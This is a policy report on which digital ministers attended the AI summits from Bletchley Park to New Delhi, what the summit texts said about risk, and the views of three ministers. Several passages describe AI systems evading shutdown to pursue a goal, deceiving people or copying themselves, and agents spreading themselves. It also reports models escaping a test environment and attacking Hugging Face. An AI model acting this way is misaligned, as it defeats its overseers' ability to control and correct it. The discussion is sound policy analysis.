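# Digital ministers at the AI summits, from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

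## Which ministers came to which summits?

Governments, companies and researchers met to discuss artificial intelligence at four international summits between November 2023 and February 2026. The United Kingdom hosted the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. South Korea and the UK co-hosted the second in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. France held the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, as co-chair. India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. It was the first of the series in the Global South, as Nolan noted in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

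The summits' titles reflect a change of subject. Bletchley dealt with the dangers of the most advanced systems and how governments could address them together. In *France's AI Action Summit*, the Washington think tank CSIS interpreted the Paris meeting's name as a move from an exclusive focus on safety towards "action", meaning AI adoption. This slightly overstates the change, since the Seoul summit had already put innovation and inclusivity beside safety on its agenda. The theme in New Delhi was "People, Planet, and Progress", and one of the seven working groups dealt with safety.

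The early summits concentrated on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a frontier model of 2023 is no longer one in 2026. Governments single these models out because their abilities are broad and hard to predict. A system built to write text and computer code may also turn out to help somebody break into a network or work with a dangerous pathogen. The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU endorsed at the first summit, identified cybersecurity, biotechnology and misinformation as its main areas of concern, according to Duncan in *Bletchley Declaration targets 'harms' in a new age of AI*.

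Loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, is a different worry from misuse, in which a person uses a working system to do harm. For example, a program might run unattended for days across many computers, working towards a goal slightly different from the one its developers intended, and get around attempts to shut it down because a shutdown would leave the goal unmet. Researchers disagree about how likely this is and how soon it could happen.

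Several governments set up AI safety institutes, state-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Testers might check whether a model can find a flaw in software, or whether prompts can get around its safeguards. The British government launched its institute on the second day of the Bletchley summit and has since renamed it the AI Security Institute. The US government announced its own, within its national standards agency, at about the same time. In Seoul, South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, said his country would open one during 2024.

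### The attendance record

Governments gave this subject to people with different titles. The photographs with Duncan's article show the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, at Bletchley, with a Chinese vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, and Ukraine's deputy minister for digital transformation, Georgii Dubynskyi. Here, "digital minister" means any member of a government responsible for technology, digital affairs or AI, whatever their office.

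It is hard to work out which ministers came to which summit, because the official lists name governments and organisations but not the people who represented them. The Seoul list, which the UK government published as *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), names 20 governments. Ministers of 27 countries agreed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, but eight of those countries, including Kenya and Nigeria, are not on the list. China is on the list but is not one of the 27. A country's endorsement of a text is therefore poor evidence that its minister attended in person. CSIS explained in *The AI Seoul Summit* that the meeting took place partly online, so even a government on the list may have joined only by video.

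The table lists a minister as present in person only if there is evidence that this particular minister attended. "Not in office" means that the person did not hold the digital post at the time. "Not established" means that it is unclear whether the minister attended, even if the country certainly took part.

| Minister | Country and office | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
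|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Josephine Teo | Singapore: communications and information, later digital development and information | In person | Another person represented the country (Janil Puthucheary) | In person | In person |
| Omar Al Olama | United Arab Emirates: AI, digital economy and remote work | In person | Not established | Not established | In person |
| Ashwini Vaishnaw | India: electronics and IT, also railways | Another person represented the country (Rajeev Chandrasekhar) | Not established | Another person represented the country (Narendra Modi) | In person |
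| Abdullah Alghamdi | Saudi Arabia: president of the data and AI authority | Not established | In person | In person | Not established |
| Lee Jong-ho | South Korea: science and ICT | In person | In person | Not in office | Not in office |
| Michelle Donelan | UK: science, innovation and technology | In person | In person | Not in office | Not in office |
| Peter Kyle | UK: science, innovation and technology | Not in office | Not in office | In person | Not in office |
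| Clara Chappaz | France: AI and digital affairs | Not in office | Not in office | In person | Not in office |
| François-Philippe Champagne | Canada: innovation, science and industry | In person | Not established | Not established | Not in office |

Teo has the fullest confirmed record, having attended three of the four summits. She represented Singapore in Britain while the prime minister took part by video, according to *Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong's Participation in the AI Safety Summit* (2023), from Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The new prime minister, Lawrence Wong, joined the leaders' session in Seoul remotely, and Janil Puthucheary, a senior minister of state in Teo's ministry and in the health ministry, went in person, according to the foreign ministry's *Prime Minister Lawrence Wong's Participation in the Artificial Intelligence Seoul Summit* (2024). Teo attended in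 Paris, and in New Delhi on 19 and 20 February 2026. By then Singapore had co-chaired the Indian summit's working group on science with India and Canada, according to its digital ministry's *Minister Josephine Teo's Visit to India for India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

There is good evidence that Al Olama attended the Bletchley and New Delhi summits, but not that he attended those in Seoul or Paris. Press photographs show the Emirati minister with Donelan at Bletchley. *On behalf of the UAE President, Crown Prince of Abu Dhabi arrives* (Abu Dhabi Media Office, 2026) lists him in the New Delhi delegation led by the crown prince, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan. A delegation list is weaker evidence than a speaking role, but a Turkish-language report from Al-Ain News, *Yapay zekâ etki zirvesi*, also described Al Olama on a panel there with Costa Rica's science minister and Sriram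 Krishnan, a White House policy adviser. The UAE took part in the Seoul summit and endorsed the Paris statement, but neither fact shows who represented it.

Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior minister in Vaishnaw's ministry, represented India at Bletchley. India also attended the Seoul summit, but it is not established who represented it. Modi represented India in Paris and co-chaired the summit with the French president, Emmanuel Macron, as the Embassy of India in Paris reported in *Prime Minister co-chairs AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). It is still unclear whether Vaishnaw went with him.

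Vaishnaw probably did not attend the Paris summit. He is also India's railways minister, and the summit fell during the Maha Kumbh, a vast Hindu pilgrimage at Prayagraj. On 10 February, the summit's opening day, Lokmat Times carried an agency report from New Delhi, *All 8 stations in Prayagraj area fully functional* (2025), in which Vaishnaw said about 330 trains had carried 1.25 million passengers the previous day. On 12 February, the day after the summit closed, he was in the railway ministry's war room in New Delhi, according to News On AIR's *Railway Minister Ashwani Vaishnaw Reviews Prayagraj Crowd Management* (2025). The official who briefed reporters on AI during Modi's trip was S. Krishnan, the IT ministry's senior civil servant, as LatestLY reported in *India Keen on Innovation-driven AI, Its Responsible Use* (2025). None of this proves Vaishnaw was absent, since a minister can issue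 railway statistics from anywhere and Paris is a night's flight from Delhi. He later credited India with a pivotal role in the leaders' statement in a LinkedIn post, which Daily Excelsior covered in *India played pivotal role in shaping Paris AI summit leaders' statement*.

A year later Vaishnaw hosted the New Delhi summit, which the IT ministry organised. Vaishnaw chaired the press conference that introduced it, as Digital India recorded in *India AI Impact Summit Receives Phenomenal Global Response*. At the summit, Vaishnaw set out the government's AI strategy.

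Alghamdi runs an agency, the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority, and does the work that a digital minister does elsewhere. Alghamdi represented the kingdom in Seoul, according to Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins global leaders at Seoul summit to advance AI safety* (2024), and was in Paris as part of a delegation under the foreign minister, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, according to the Saudi Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *On behalf of His Royal Highness the Crown Prince* (2025). Alghamdi's attendance in New Delhi is less certain. Before the summit, Middle East AI News's *Gulf states head to India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) announced that Alghamdi would lead the Saudi delegation. Alghamdi may well have been there, but the official pictured in Arab News's *Saudi Arabia highlights responsible leadership at AI Impact Summit in India* (2026) was Abdulrahman Habib, the authority's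 deputy chief strategy officer.

Lee and Donelan co-chaired the ministers' session in Seoul. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit day 1 and 2 programme* (2024) had scheduled them to do so, and Philippine News Agency's *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI* (2024) includes a photograph of them at the session. In a welcoming speech that day, Lee recalled meeting Donelan at Bletchley the year before, according to The Asia Business Daily. Kyle and Chappaz both took up their posts after Seoul and left them before New Delhi, so Paris was the only summit either could have attended as digital minister.

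Champagne chaired a roundtable at Bletchley. Canada was among the governments in Seoul, but that does not establish that Champagne attended. Attendance is even less certain for two other ministers, Paula Ingabire of Rwanda and Bosun Tijani of Nigeria, who are not confirmed to have attended any of the four summits. Both their countries are among the 27 that supported the ministers' statement, but of the two, only Rwanda is on the British list of governments in Seoul.

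No minister is confirmed to have attended all four summits. Teo missed Seoul, Vaishnaw missed Bletchley, and changes of office rule out Lee, Donelan, Kyle, Chappaz and Champagne. Al Olama and Alghamdi could have attended all four, since each is confirmed at two and their attendance at the other two is unknown. Ingabire and Tijani could have as well, but the evidence for them is much thinner.

As the summits grew, a digital minister could attend without being the person who spoke for the country. Teo represented Singapore in person at Bletchley, and Lee and Donelan ran the ministers' day in Seoul. In Paris, the Saudi foreign minister outranked Alghamdi, and the Indian prime minister chaired the summit himself. In New Delhi, Al Olama was part of a crown prince's delegation.

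### Who is still in office

The governments that hosted the first three summits have all changed their digital ministers since. In Britain, Donelan left office with the Conservative government in July 2024, and Kyle took over the department under Labour. Kyle moved to the business department in September 2025, and Liz Kendall succeeded him. In France, Anne Le Hénanff took over the AI and digital portfolio from Chappaz in October 2025. President Macron addressed the opening ceremony in New Delhi four months later. Champagne of Canada, which hosted no summit, became finance minister in March 2025.

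In South Korea, Yoo Sang-im succeeded Lee in August 2024, and Bae Kyung-hoon succeeded Yoo in July 2025. By the New Delhi summit Bae was deputy prime minister as well as minister of science and ICT, a higher rank than Lee had held. Bae spoke there at the session for heads of delegation, and The Asia Business Daily reported a separate meeting with the chief executive of Anthropic, the American AI company. Digital Today (2026), which spells the name Baek Gyeong-hun, described the minister as South Korea's chief delegate and listed cooperation on AI safety among the subjects of the Anthropic meeting. By the New Delhi summit, nobody who had held the South Korean, British or French digital post at the earlier summits still held it.

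Singapore, India and the UAE have had more continuity. Teo remained minister, although the ministry changed its name between Bletchley and New Delhi. Vaishnaw held the IT portfolio throughout the series. Al Olama was still the UAE's AI minister in October 2026, when *'Minimise catastrophes'* (Christou, 2026) reported a warning from the minister about autonomous weapons. That continuity may soon matter more, since Al Olama said in New Delhi that the UAE would co-chair the next summit with Switzerland, which is to host it in Geneva in 2027, and would then host the one after that.

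## What did their governments endorse, and what did the texts say about risk?

The four summits produced five main texts, two of them in Seoul, and none is legally binding. To endorse a text, a government only had to allow its name to be added to a list, which it could do from home, long after the summit. News reports usually call this "signing". New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration on 23 October 2024, nearly a year after the summit, according to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

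Diplomats and experts usually spend weeks drafting the final document of an international conference and leave only a few disputed passages for the meeting itself, according to Worldcrunch. The EU settled its position on the Paris statement four days before that summit opened. By the evening of 6 February 2025, all member states had agreed in a written vote that the European Commission could endorse the text for the Union, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025). Italy agreed to the endorsement but said it would decide later whether to join the platform for public interest AI, one of the statement's few concrete projects, because too few details were available.

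| | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul Declaration | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Paris statement | New Delhi Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 1 November 2023 | 21 May 2024 | 22 May 2024 | 10–11 February 2025 | 19 February 2026, published 21 February |
| Agreed by | Countries attending | Leaders | Ministers | Summit participants; the UK called it a leaders' declaration | Participating countries and organisations |
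| Endorsers | 28 countries and the EU, later New Zealand | 10 countries and the EU | 27 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission on Canada's list; some reports count 61 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency on India's latest list |
| Took part in the summit but did not endorse | None known | Ten governments, including China and India | China | More than 40 countries, including the US and the UK | About 28 countries |
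| Catastrophic harm | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | No wording | "Severe risks", including help with chemical or biological weapons | No wording | No wording |
| Loss of control | "Unintended issues of control" | No wording | Models that evade human oversight | No wording | No wording |
| Testing | Developers should test; governments will build testing tools | Support for safety institutes; joint evaluations in an annex | Outside evaluations and shared testing guidelines | No wording on safety tests | A voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks |
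| Risk thresholds | No wording | No wording | A plan to identify them before Paris | No wording | No wording |

### From a warning to a plan

The countries at Bletchley agreed their declaration on the first day, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The declaration has the starkest language of the five texts. The governments wrote that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, whether or not anyone intended it. They distinguished deliberate misuse from problems of control, and added that nobody fully understands what these models can do.

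The remedies were milder than the warning. The governments said that developers of unusually powerful systems had a particularly strong responsibility to make them safe, partly through testing. The governments themselves resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies that might differ from country to country. They did not specify what level of danger would be unacceptable, or what should happen if a model did badly in a test. This vagueness probably made it easier for China and the US to endorse the same text.

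The next day, leaders of a smaller group of ten countries and the EU met AI companies and issued a separate statement on safety testing, which the UK published as *Safety Testing* (2023). China was not part of the group. Six months later, the same ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US) and the EU endorsed the Seoul Declaration. By then, many governments shared a general concern, but in effect only this smaller group was prepared to cooperate on testing.

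The leaders' text from Seoul is mostly about that cooperation. The leaders backed the new AI safety institutes and listed in an annex ways the institutes might work together, such as sharing information about models, monitoring safety incidents and creating evaluations. The declaration doesn't mention catastrophic harm or loss of control. Ten other governments took part in the summit without endorsing the declaration, but this was hardly a refusal, since according to the text only the smaller group that endorsed it met that day.

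The Seoul Ministerial Statement, agreed on 22 May, is the only one of the five texts issued in the ministers' own name, and the most specific about danger. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) gives the full text. Eight of the statement's supporters are missing from the UK government's list of participants: Chile, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Nigeria. They may have supported it without attending, or the list, last updated three weeks after the summit, may be incomplete.

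China took part in Seoul but did not endorse the ministers' statement, though it endorsed the texts from Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi. Its reason is not established. The Seoul statement was more demanding than the other three, which may have mattered. It may also have mattered that South Korea and the UK, two American allies, drew up the agenda.

### What happened to the thresholds

A risk threshold is a level of capability or danger beyond which a model counts as a severe risk without added safeguards. To apply one, testers must first find out what a model can do with its safeguards off. Suppose it can guide someone with little training through making a dangerous pathogen. If that ability exceeds the threshold, the developer has to show that its safeguards reliably block such help, or withhold the model. Without an agreed threshold, the same test result could alarm one government but not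 another.

The ministers in Seoul named two kinds of ability that could cross such a line. The first was giving non-state groups meaningful help in developing or using chemical or biological weapons. The second was a model's capacity or tendency to evade human oversight, for example by getting around safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. With the second, the ministers described the loss of control mentioned at Bletchley in terms that a laboratory could at least try to test.

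In their statement, ministers from 27 nations and the EU planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify risk thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the summit in France. This plan did not commit their governments to adopting any thresholds. The headlines suggested a stronger promise. Computer Weekly reported that they would "set red lines on AI risk", and Donelan said that countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe".

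The day before, 16 companies had similarly committed to set their own thresholds and not to develop or deploy a system if they could not reduce its risks sufficiently. By the Paris summit, CSIS reported, many of them had met their commitments, although none presented its safety framework there. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet complained in *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, that the summit programme had left no room for companies to do so.

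The governments did not get as far with their half of the work. The Paris statement neither sets a threshold nor proposes one. Its endorsers only praised the earlier summits and took note of "the voluntary commitments launched there". There had been an opportunity to do more, since a working group on AI governance, whose members included 29 states and seven technology companies, met for seven months before the summit. But in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, its Indian and French chairs, Singh and Verdier, described its task as finding points of consensus and mapping the field, with safety frameworks as one topic among several.

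The New Delhi text has no threshold either, and there is no sign of a separate agreement on one between New Delhi and December 2026. India and the US joined eight other countries in a declaration that November, but it was about securing AI supply chains, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). The thresholds that came out of Seoul are therefore each company's own, and governments have no common threshold to compare them with.

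### The two refusals in Paris

The French hosts had invited far more countries than the British, and participants came from more than 100. Most of the attention went to the US and the UK, which would not endorse the resulting text, but many other participating countries did not endorse it either. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as endorsers, while Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* gave the total as 61 countries. Saudi Arabia's foreign minister was in Paris, but the country is not on the Canadian list.

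Britain briefly explained why it did not sign. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quoted a government spokesperson as saying that the government agreed with much of the declaration but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and thought it did not adequately address the harder questions about national security. Five months later, Twycross (2025), a minister replying to a question in the House of Lords, repeated this explanation almost word for word and pointed out that Britain had joined other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

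The complaint describes the text fairly. The only specific danger the endorsers committed to keep addressing was the risk to information integrity. A note in the copy reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) limits the statement to civil uses of AI, which would explain why it does not mention weapons. This limit does not explain why the statement leaves out cyberattacks and biotechnology, because according to the note the earlier summits had the same limit, and governments still raised both dangers at Bletchley.

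Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, was not convinced by the British account. He told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what in the statement the government disagreed with. Downing Street denied that it had followed Washington. Campos and Touzet suggested, more generously, that Britain may have been defending the legacy of Bletchley.

The US government declined to explain why it did not sign the Paris statement, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS reported that the administration disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The best public evidence of the administration's thinking is Vice President JD Vance's speech in Paris. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was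 taking off, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). The speech does not fully explain the refusal, since the statement would not have regulated anybody. If the reports are right, Britain wanted more in the text about security and governance, while the US wanted less about cooperation and inclusion.

### Why both came back in New Delhi

Both governments endorsed the New Delhi Declaration a year later. China also endorsed it, making it the first of these texts since Bletchley to have both American and Chinese support. According to Fortune (2026), observers had expected the declaration on Friday 20 February 2026, but it did not appear until late on Saturday. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft that officials circulated in Brussels on 10 February, is almost identical to the final version, with placeholders for the endorsers'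 names, so the wording can hardly have caused the delay.

The number of names grew after the summit:

- On 21 February India announced 88 endorsers. IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw counted 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026).
- By 24 February the total was 91, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).
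- The list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has since reached 92, with the addition of Colombia. The date is unclear, but an Indian government magazine, in New India Samachar's *The world adopted the New Delhi AI Declaration* (2026), still gave 91 in its issue for the second half of March.

The two organisations are the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. About 118 countries took part in the summit, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026), so nearly a quarter of them are still not on the list. Nigeria and Türkiye are the only ones of the original 28 Bletchley countries missing from it.

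The New Delhi Declaration does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". Under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", the endorsers recognised the importance of security in AI systems and of industry-led voluntary measures. They also welcomed a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices that anybody could adapt. Most of the remaining text is about access to computing resources, skills, scientific research and energy efficiency. The endorsers generally "take note" of initiatives without promising to join them.

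This makes the American return easier to understand. The Paris text referred to the UN, human rights, gender equality and linguistic diversity. The Indian text mentions none of these and instead includes a phrase about respecting national sovereignty. Britain's return is harder to reconcile with its objections of February 2025, because the New Delhi text is no clearer on global governance than the Paris one and no stronger on national security. If Britain had applied those objections consistently, it would have refused again. Perhaps ministers had decided that another absence would be too damaging. Britain and the US have made the same choice on all five texts, which is compatible with Downing Street's denial but does not support it.

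### Did the summits trade safety for breadth?

Critics had made this charge before New Delhi. The Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, urged countries not to endorse the Paris statement, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity", as CSIS reported. Campos and Touzet judged the summit a setback for managing AI risk, at a time when research suggested that developers were far from reliably controlling their systems.

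The hosts answered that a technology which affects everybody should not be the business of a few rich countries. Bletchley had room for 100 people from about 30 countries, while the Paris summit brought together more than 1,000 from over 100 countries. India presented its declaration as a step towards "AI for All", based on equity and access. Three African countries endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and 12 have endorsed the New Delhi one. The hosts' argument has some merit, because a country whose schools and hospitals cannot get the technology has good reason to put access before the behaviour of models that it does not build. President Macron also told the Paris summit that AI needed rules in order to move forward.

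But this argument does not explain why the earlier subjects disappeared, because it is only a reason to add new ones. The ministers' statement from Seoul has sections on innovation and inclusivity as well as safety. It covers small businesses, developing countries and the UN's development goals, and still contains the plan for thresholds. Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all endorsed it. The warning of catastrophe at Bletchley did not keep China or the US away either.

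A better defence is that agreement gets harder as more countries take part, which CSIS acknowledged in the case of Paris. That may well be true of thresholds, which are technical and contentious. It is less persuasive for a sentence recognising that people could lose control of an AI system, because 28 countries and the EU had already accepted one in 2023. The hosts' priorities and the change of government in Washington seem more likely causes than the number of countries, although the public texts do not show how much each contributed.

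Wider participation could also have improved the testing. A safeguard that works in English may fail in Swahili or Tamil, and the ministers in Seoul had already asked for test methods that take account of linguistic diversity. In New Delhi, organisations made a voluntary commitment to develop data and benchmarks for under-represented languages, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*. The commitment's stated purpose was to make AI systems work well for more people, not to find out whether they were dangerous.

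## What have Teo, Al Olama and Vaishnaw said about AI risk?

Josephine Teo of Singapore, Omar Al Olama of the UAE and Ashwini Vaishnaw of India have all warned of serious harm from AI, but they have different harms in mind. Teo talks most about testing and trust, Al Olama about misuse and who has access to the technology, and Vaishnaw about deepfakes. All three stayed in office through all four summits, so their statements can be compared over time. In speeches, they can also choose their own wording without needing the agreement of 90 other governments.

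### Josephine Teo

On 1 November 2023 Teo chaired one of eight roundtables at Bletchley Park, on the risk of losing control of frontier AI. The summary, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), is more open to drastic measures than any text that governments endorsed at the summits. According to the summary, the models of the time posed no existential risk, but there was too little evidence to rule out such a risk from future systems if they were misaligned (pursuing goals their developers did not intend), misused or poorly controlled. It suggests that greater restrictions on some frontier development, "or potentially even a pause", might be suitable while safety research continued, though such measures would depend on governments being able to stop "bad actors" from getting around them.

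The British government, as host of the summit, wrote and published these summaries after discussing the main points of each roundtable with its chair. McElroy's *Five ideas to tackle AI frontier threats*, in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, nevertheless presents the passage about a pause as a direct quotation from Teo. The summary is evidence that people at her table discussed a pause, but not that she wanted one.

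One part of the summary is now out of date. It called AI systems "relatively easily controlled" because they needed human prompting, generally failed at planning over time and could do little in the real world. But in July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*).

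In November 2024, a year after the Bletchley summit, Teo and Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, signed an agreement on AI safety during her visit to London. Teo said global discussions take longer, so "we have to move when we are able to". In *Singapore and UK governments partner on AI safety efforts*, Thian listed the agreement's four areas: research into safer systems, international standards, exchanges between the two countries' safety institutes, and ways of testing a system throughout its life. Singapore's designated institute was the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. Earlier agreements between the two governments had dealt with their own use of data and AI.

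In Paris in February 2025 she announced the results of some of this work, according to her ministry's statement, *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* (MDDI, 2025). The most ambitious project was a joint test with Japan and other members of the international network of safety institutes. It examined whether the safeguards in language models work in languages other than English, since developers train and test mostly in English. Singapore brought together experts to cover ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu, and five categories: violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, privacy, and jailbreaking (using prompts to get around a model's safeguards). The ministry announced the report without saying which languages or models did badly.

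None of the five categories deals specifically with weapons of mass destruction or with models that evade human oversight, the dangers that ministers had named in Seoul nine months earlier. The exercise is still somewhat relevant to such misuse, because someone who can bypass a safeguard in Kiswahili can misuse the model even if the safeguard works in English.

Teo also published the findings of a red-teaming exercise, in which people try to make a model produce harmful output. More than 50 participants from nine Asia-Pacific countries looked for cultural stereotypes in four models. Third, she announced a pilot project to bring together companies that use generative AI and firms that test it.

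The Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for AI safety researchers, came out of a meeting that Teo opened on 26 April 2025, a week before a general election. Teo said in *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI* (2025) that voters choose who makes decisions on their behalf but have little say over who shapes AI. The planning committee included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers who have warned about advanced AI, as well as Xue Lan and Zhang Yaqin from China. By then Teo was saying that AI systems could "plan, delegate and execute complex tasks", which the Bletchley summary had said they generally could not do. She asked the researchers for a roadmap that governments could use, because important research often failed to reach policymakers.

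At the New Delhi summit, a moderator asked Teo how to turn the science into practice. She gave the example of IKEA, which tests a couch by having it jumped on perhaps 25,000 times so that parents do not have to test it themselves (*Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*, 2026). She said that people who use AI are in no position to set safety conditions either, so governments have to decide where to make requirements mandatory and where industry could manage the risk, for example through insurance. She was wary of badly aimed rules, which might give citizens "a false promise" of protection.

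Teo recommended that Southeast Asia start with "near and present dangers", and named two, abusive AI-generated images and cyberattacks. She reasoned that if the discussion felt too theoretical, her fellow ministers would lose interest and never build the foundations for cooperation. Singapore had already passed a law requiring online services to remove harmful images once notified. Teo's approach is sensible for getting a regional agreement started, but dangers that have not yet hurt any voters, such as loss of control, will stay near the bottom of the list until they do.

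Teo raised that danger herself three months later in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (2026), which she gave to safety researchers in Singapore on 18 May. She said that cyberattacks might be "just the tip of the iceberg" and that experts were also worried about loss of control. She added that some studies already suggested AI agents would try to spread themselves at the expense of everything else people care about. She spent much longer on fraud, jobs and Singapore's dependence on a few foreign companies whose systems it could not fully inspect. To give buyers more confidence, she announced a scheme to accredit independent AI testers. She also told developers that they were "no longer creating ordinary consumer products", which seems hard to reconcile with the sofa example.

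Singapore wants to be a leading AI hub, so people may suspect that its government will prefer toolkits and voluntary tests to rules that might drive companies away. Teo said in May that safety was not "a brake on innovation" but part of what Singapore had to offer. She argued that businesses would put AI into important systems only if they trusted it, so a well-governed hub might eventually attract more of them than one that was merely fast. The argument is persuasive for a bank choosing software, but weaker for the most advanced models, because Singapore does not build them and their developers do not need its approval.

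Teo's most far-reaching proposal builds on a comparison she made in New Delhi, where she said that Singapore makes neither Boeings nor Airbuses but could not run a busy airport without caring how aircraft are built, maintained and guided through the air. On 17 September 2026 she wrote on LinkedIn that AI would in time need a system similar to aviation's. As Lee reported, Teo pointed to the thousands of standards and regulations that cover everything from aircraft manufacture to airspace management. Airlines also have to train their staff and apply safeguards consistently, or nobody would board. Singapore's first steps were to develop ways of testing AI systems, improve its own ability to evaluate advanced models and give organisations practical guidance.

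Five days earlier, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called on AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had supported the idea. Teo wrote that safeguards needed more research and that "this takes time", but, in Lee's account, she did not call for a slowdown.

Teo's comparison with aviation implies more than she has yet proposed. An aviation authority can refuse to let an aircraft fly. None of the Singaporean measures she cited (a testing toolkit called AI Verify, a safety institute and a set of reference guides) gives anyone that power over an AI model. Aviation rules also rest on a good understanding of why aircraft crash, but Teo had said in April 2025 that AI safety, unlike aviation, was still a young science.

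### Omar Al Olama

Al Olama's warning was blunter than Teo's and came before the first summit. He told a conference in Dubai on 11 October 2023 that governments had to address the risks of AI now to prevent a "big catastrophe", according to Cabral in *'Big catastrophe' looms if it takes too long to regulate AI*. His biggest fear was that they would take too long, and he said waiting 20 years would be too late. He thought the range of dangers was too large to pinpoint, but he was mainly concerned about people who were ahead of both industry and regulators and could use AI to cause widespread damage. He also mentioned military drones, which he said might work well until something went wrong.

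In the same speech, Al Olama said, "You can't govern AI. It is impossible." He meant that AI can't be governed as a single tool. In his view, a self-driving car needs different rules from a language model or a computer vision system, so governments should regulate the uses of AI in each industry.

That works well for the car, but a general-purpose model is harder because customers will use it in ways its developer never considered, and it may do damage before it has any customers. OpenAI's models were still in a test environment when they broke out and attacked Hugging Face, so rules for hospitals, banks or transport would probably not have covered them. Three weeks after the speech, Al Olama's government endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which covers frontier models in any industry.

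By July 2026 Al Olama was emphasising the risk of tyranny instead. At the opening of a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva, he said that people must shape the technology to avoid it, The National reported. To prevent tyranny, he said, AI had to be accessible to "the many ... not just the few". He wanted technological infrastructure spread around the world, and an independent judiciary to ensure that bodies like the UN could shape AI's future.

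Al Olama's remedies for "tyranny" target concentrated power rather than a machine that rules over people. More data centres in more countries would weaken the hold of a few companies and states, but they would not stop a system from evading its operators, and wider access could make misuse easier. His emphasis therefore moved from misuse in 2023 to concentrated power in 2026. His warning about autonomous weapons that October was closer to his earlier fear about drones. Loss of control has not been his main concern in any of these statements.

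Al Olama combined his warning in Geneva with a plea for optimism. That was a hard case to make because, days earlier, the UN's scientific panel on AI had warned that the technology was advancing faster than scientists could fully understand it or governments could regulate it. He has an obvious interest in a hopeful message, since the UAE has made AI investment a priority for more than a decade and Microsoft's AI Economy Institute ranks it first in the world for adoption.

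Al Olama had responded to such doubts in Dubai by saying that people should channel their fear "towards the future that you want to create" and cooperate, which is advice about attitude more than policy. At the Geneva meeting, Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science and technology minister, objected more specifically to talk of access. "Access alone is not inclusion", she said, pointing out that 2.2 billion people still had no basic internet connection. Al Olama's call for infrastructure partly addresses this objection, though he did not say who would pay for it.

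### Ashwini Vaishnaw

Vaishnaw calls his approach "techno-legal". The law forbids certain uses of AI, and technical tools help prevent them or prove that they happened. If a law forbids faked videos of politicians, for example, a court still has to establish that a video is fake. A detection tool can help only if it is reliable enough for a judge to accept. According to News On AIR's *Union Minister Vaishnaw says AI regulation must follow techno-legal approach* (2026), he asked for detectors of that standard at Davos in January 2026, along with tools to reduce bias and to make models "unlearn" unwanted material before their release.

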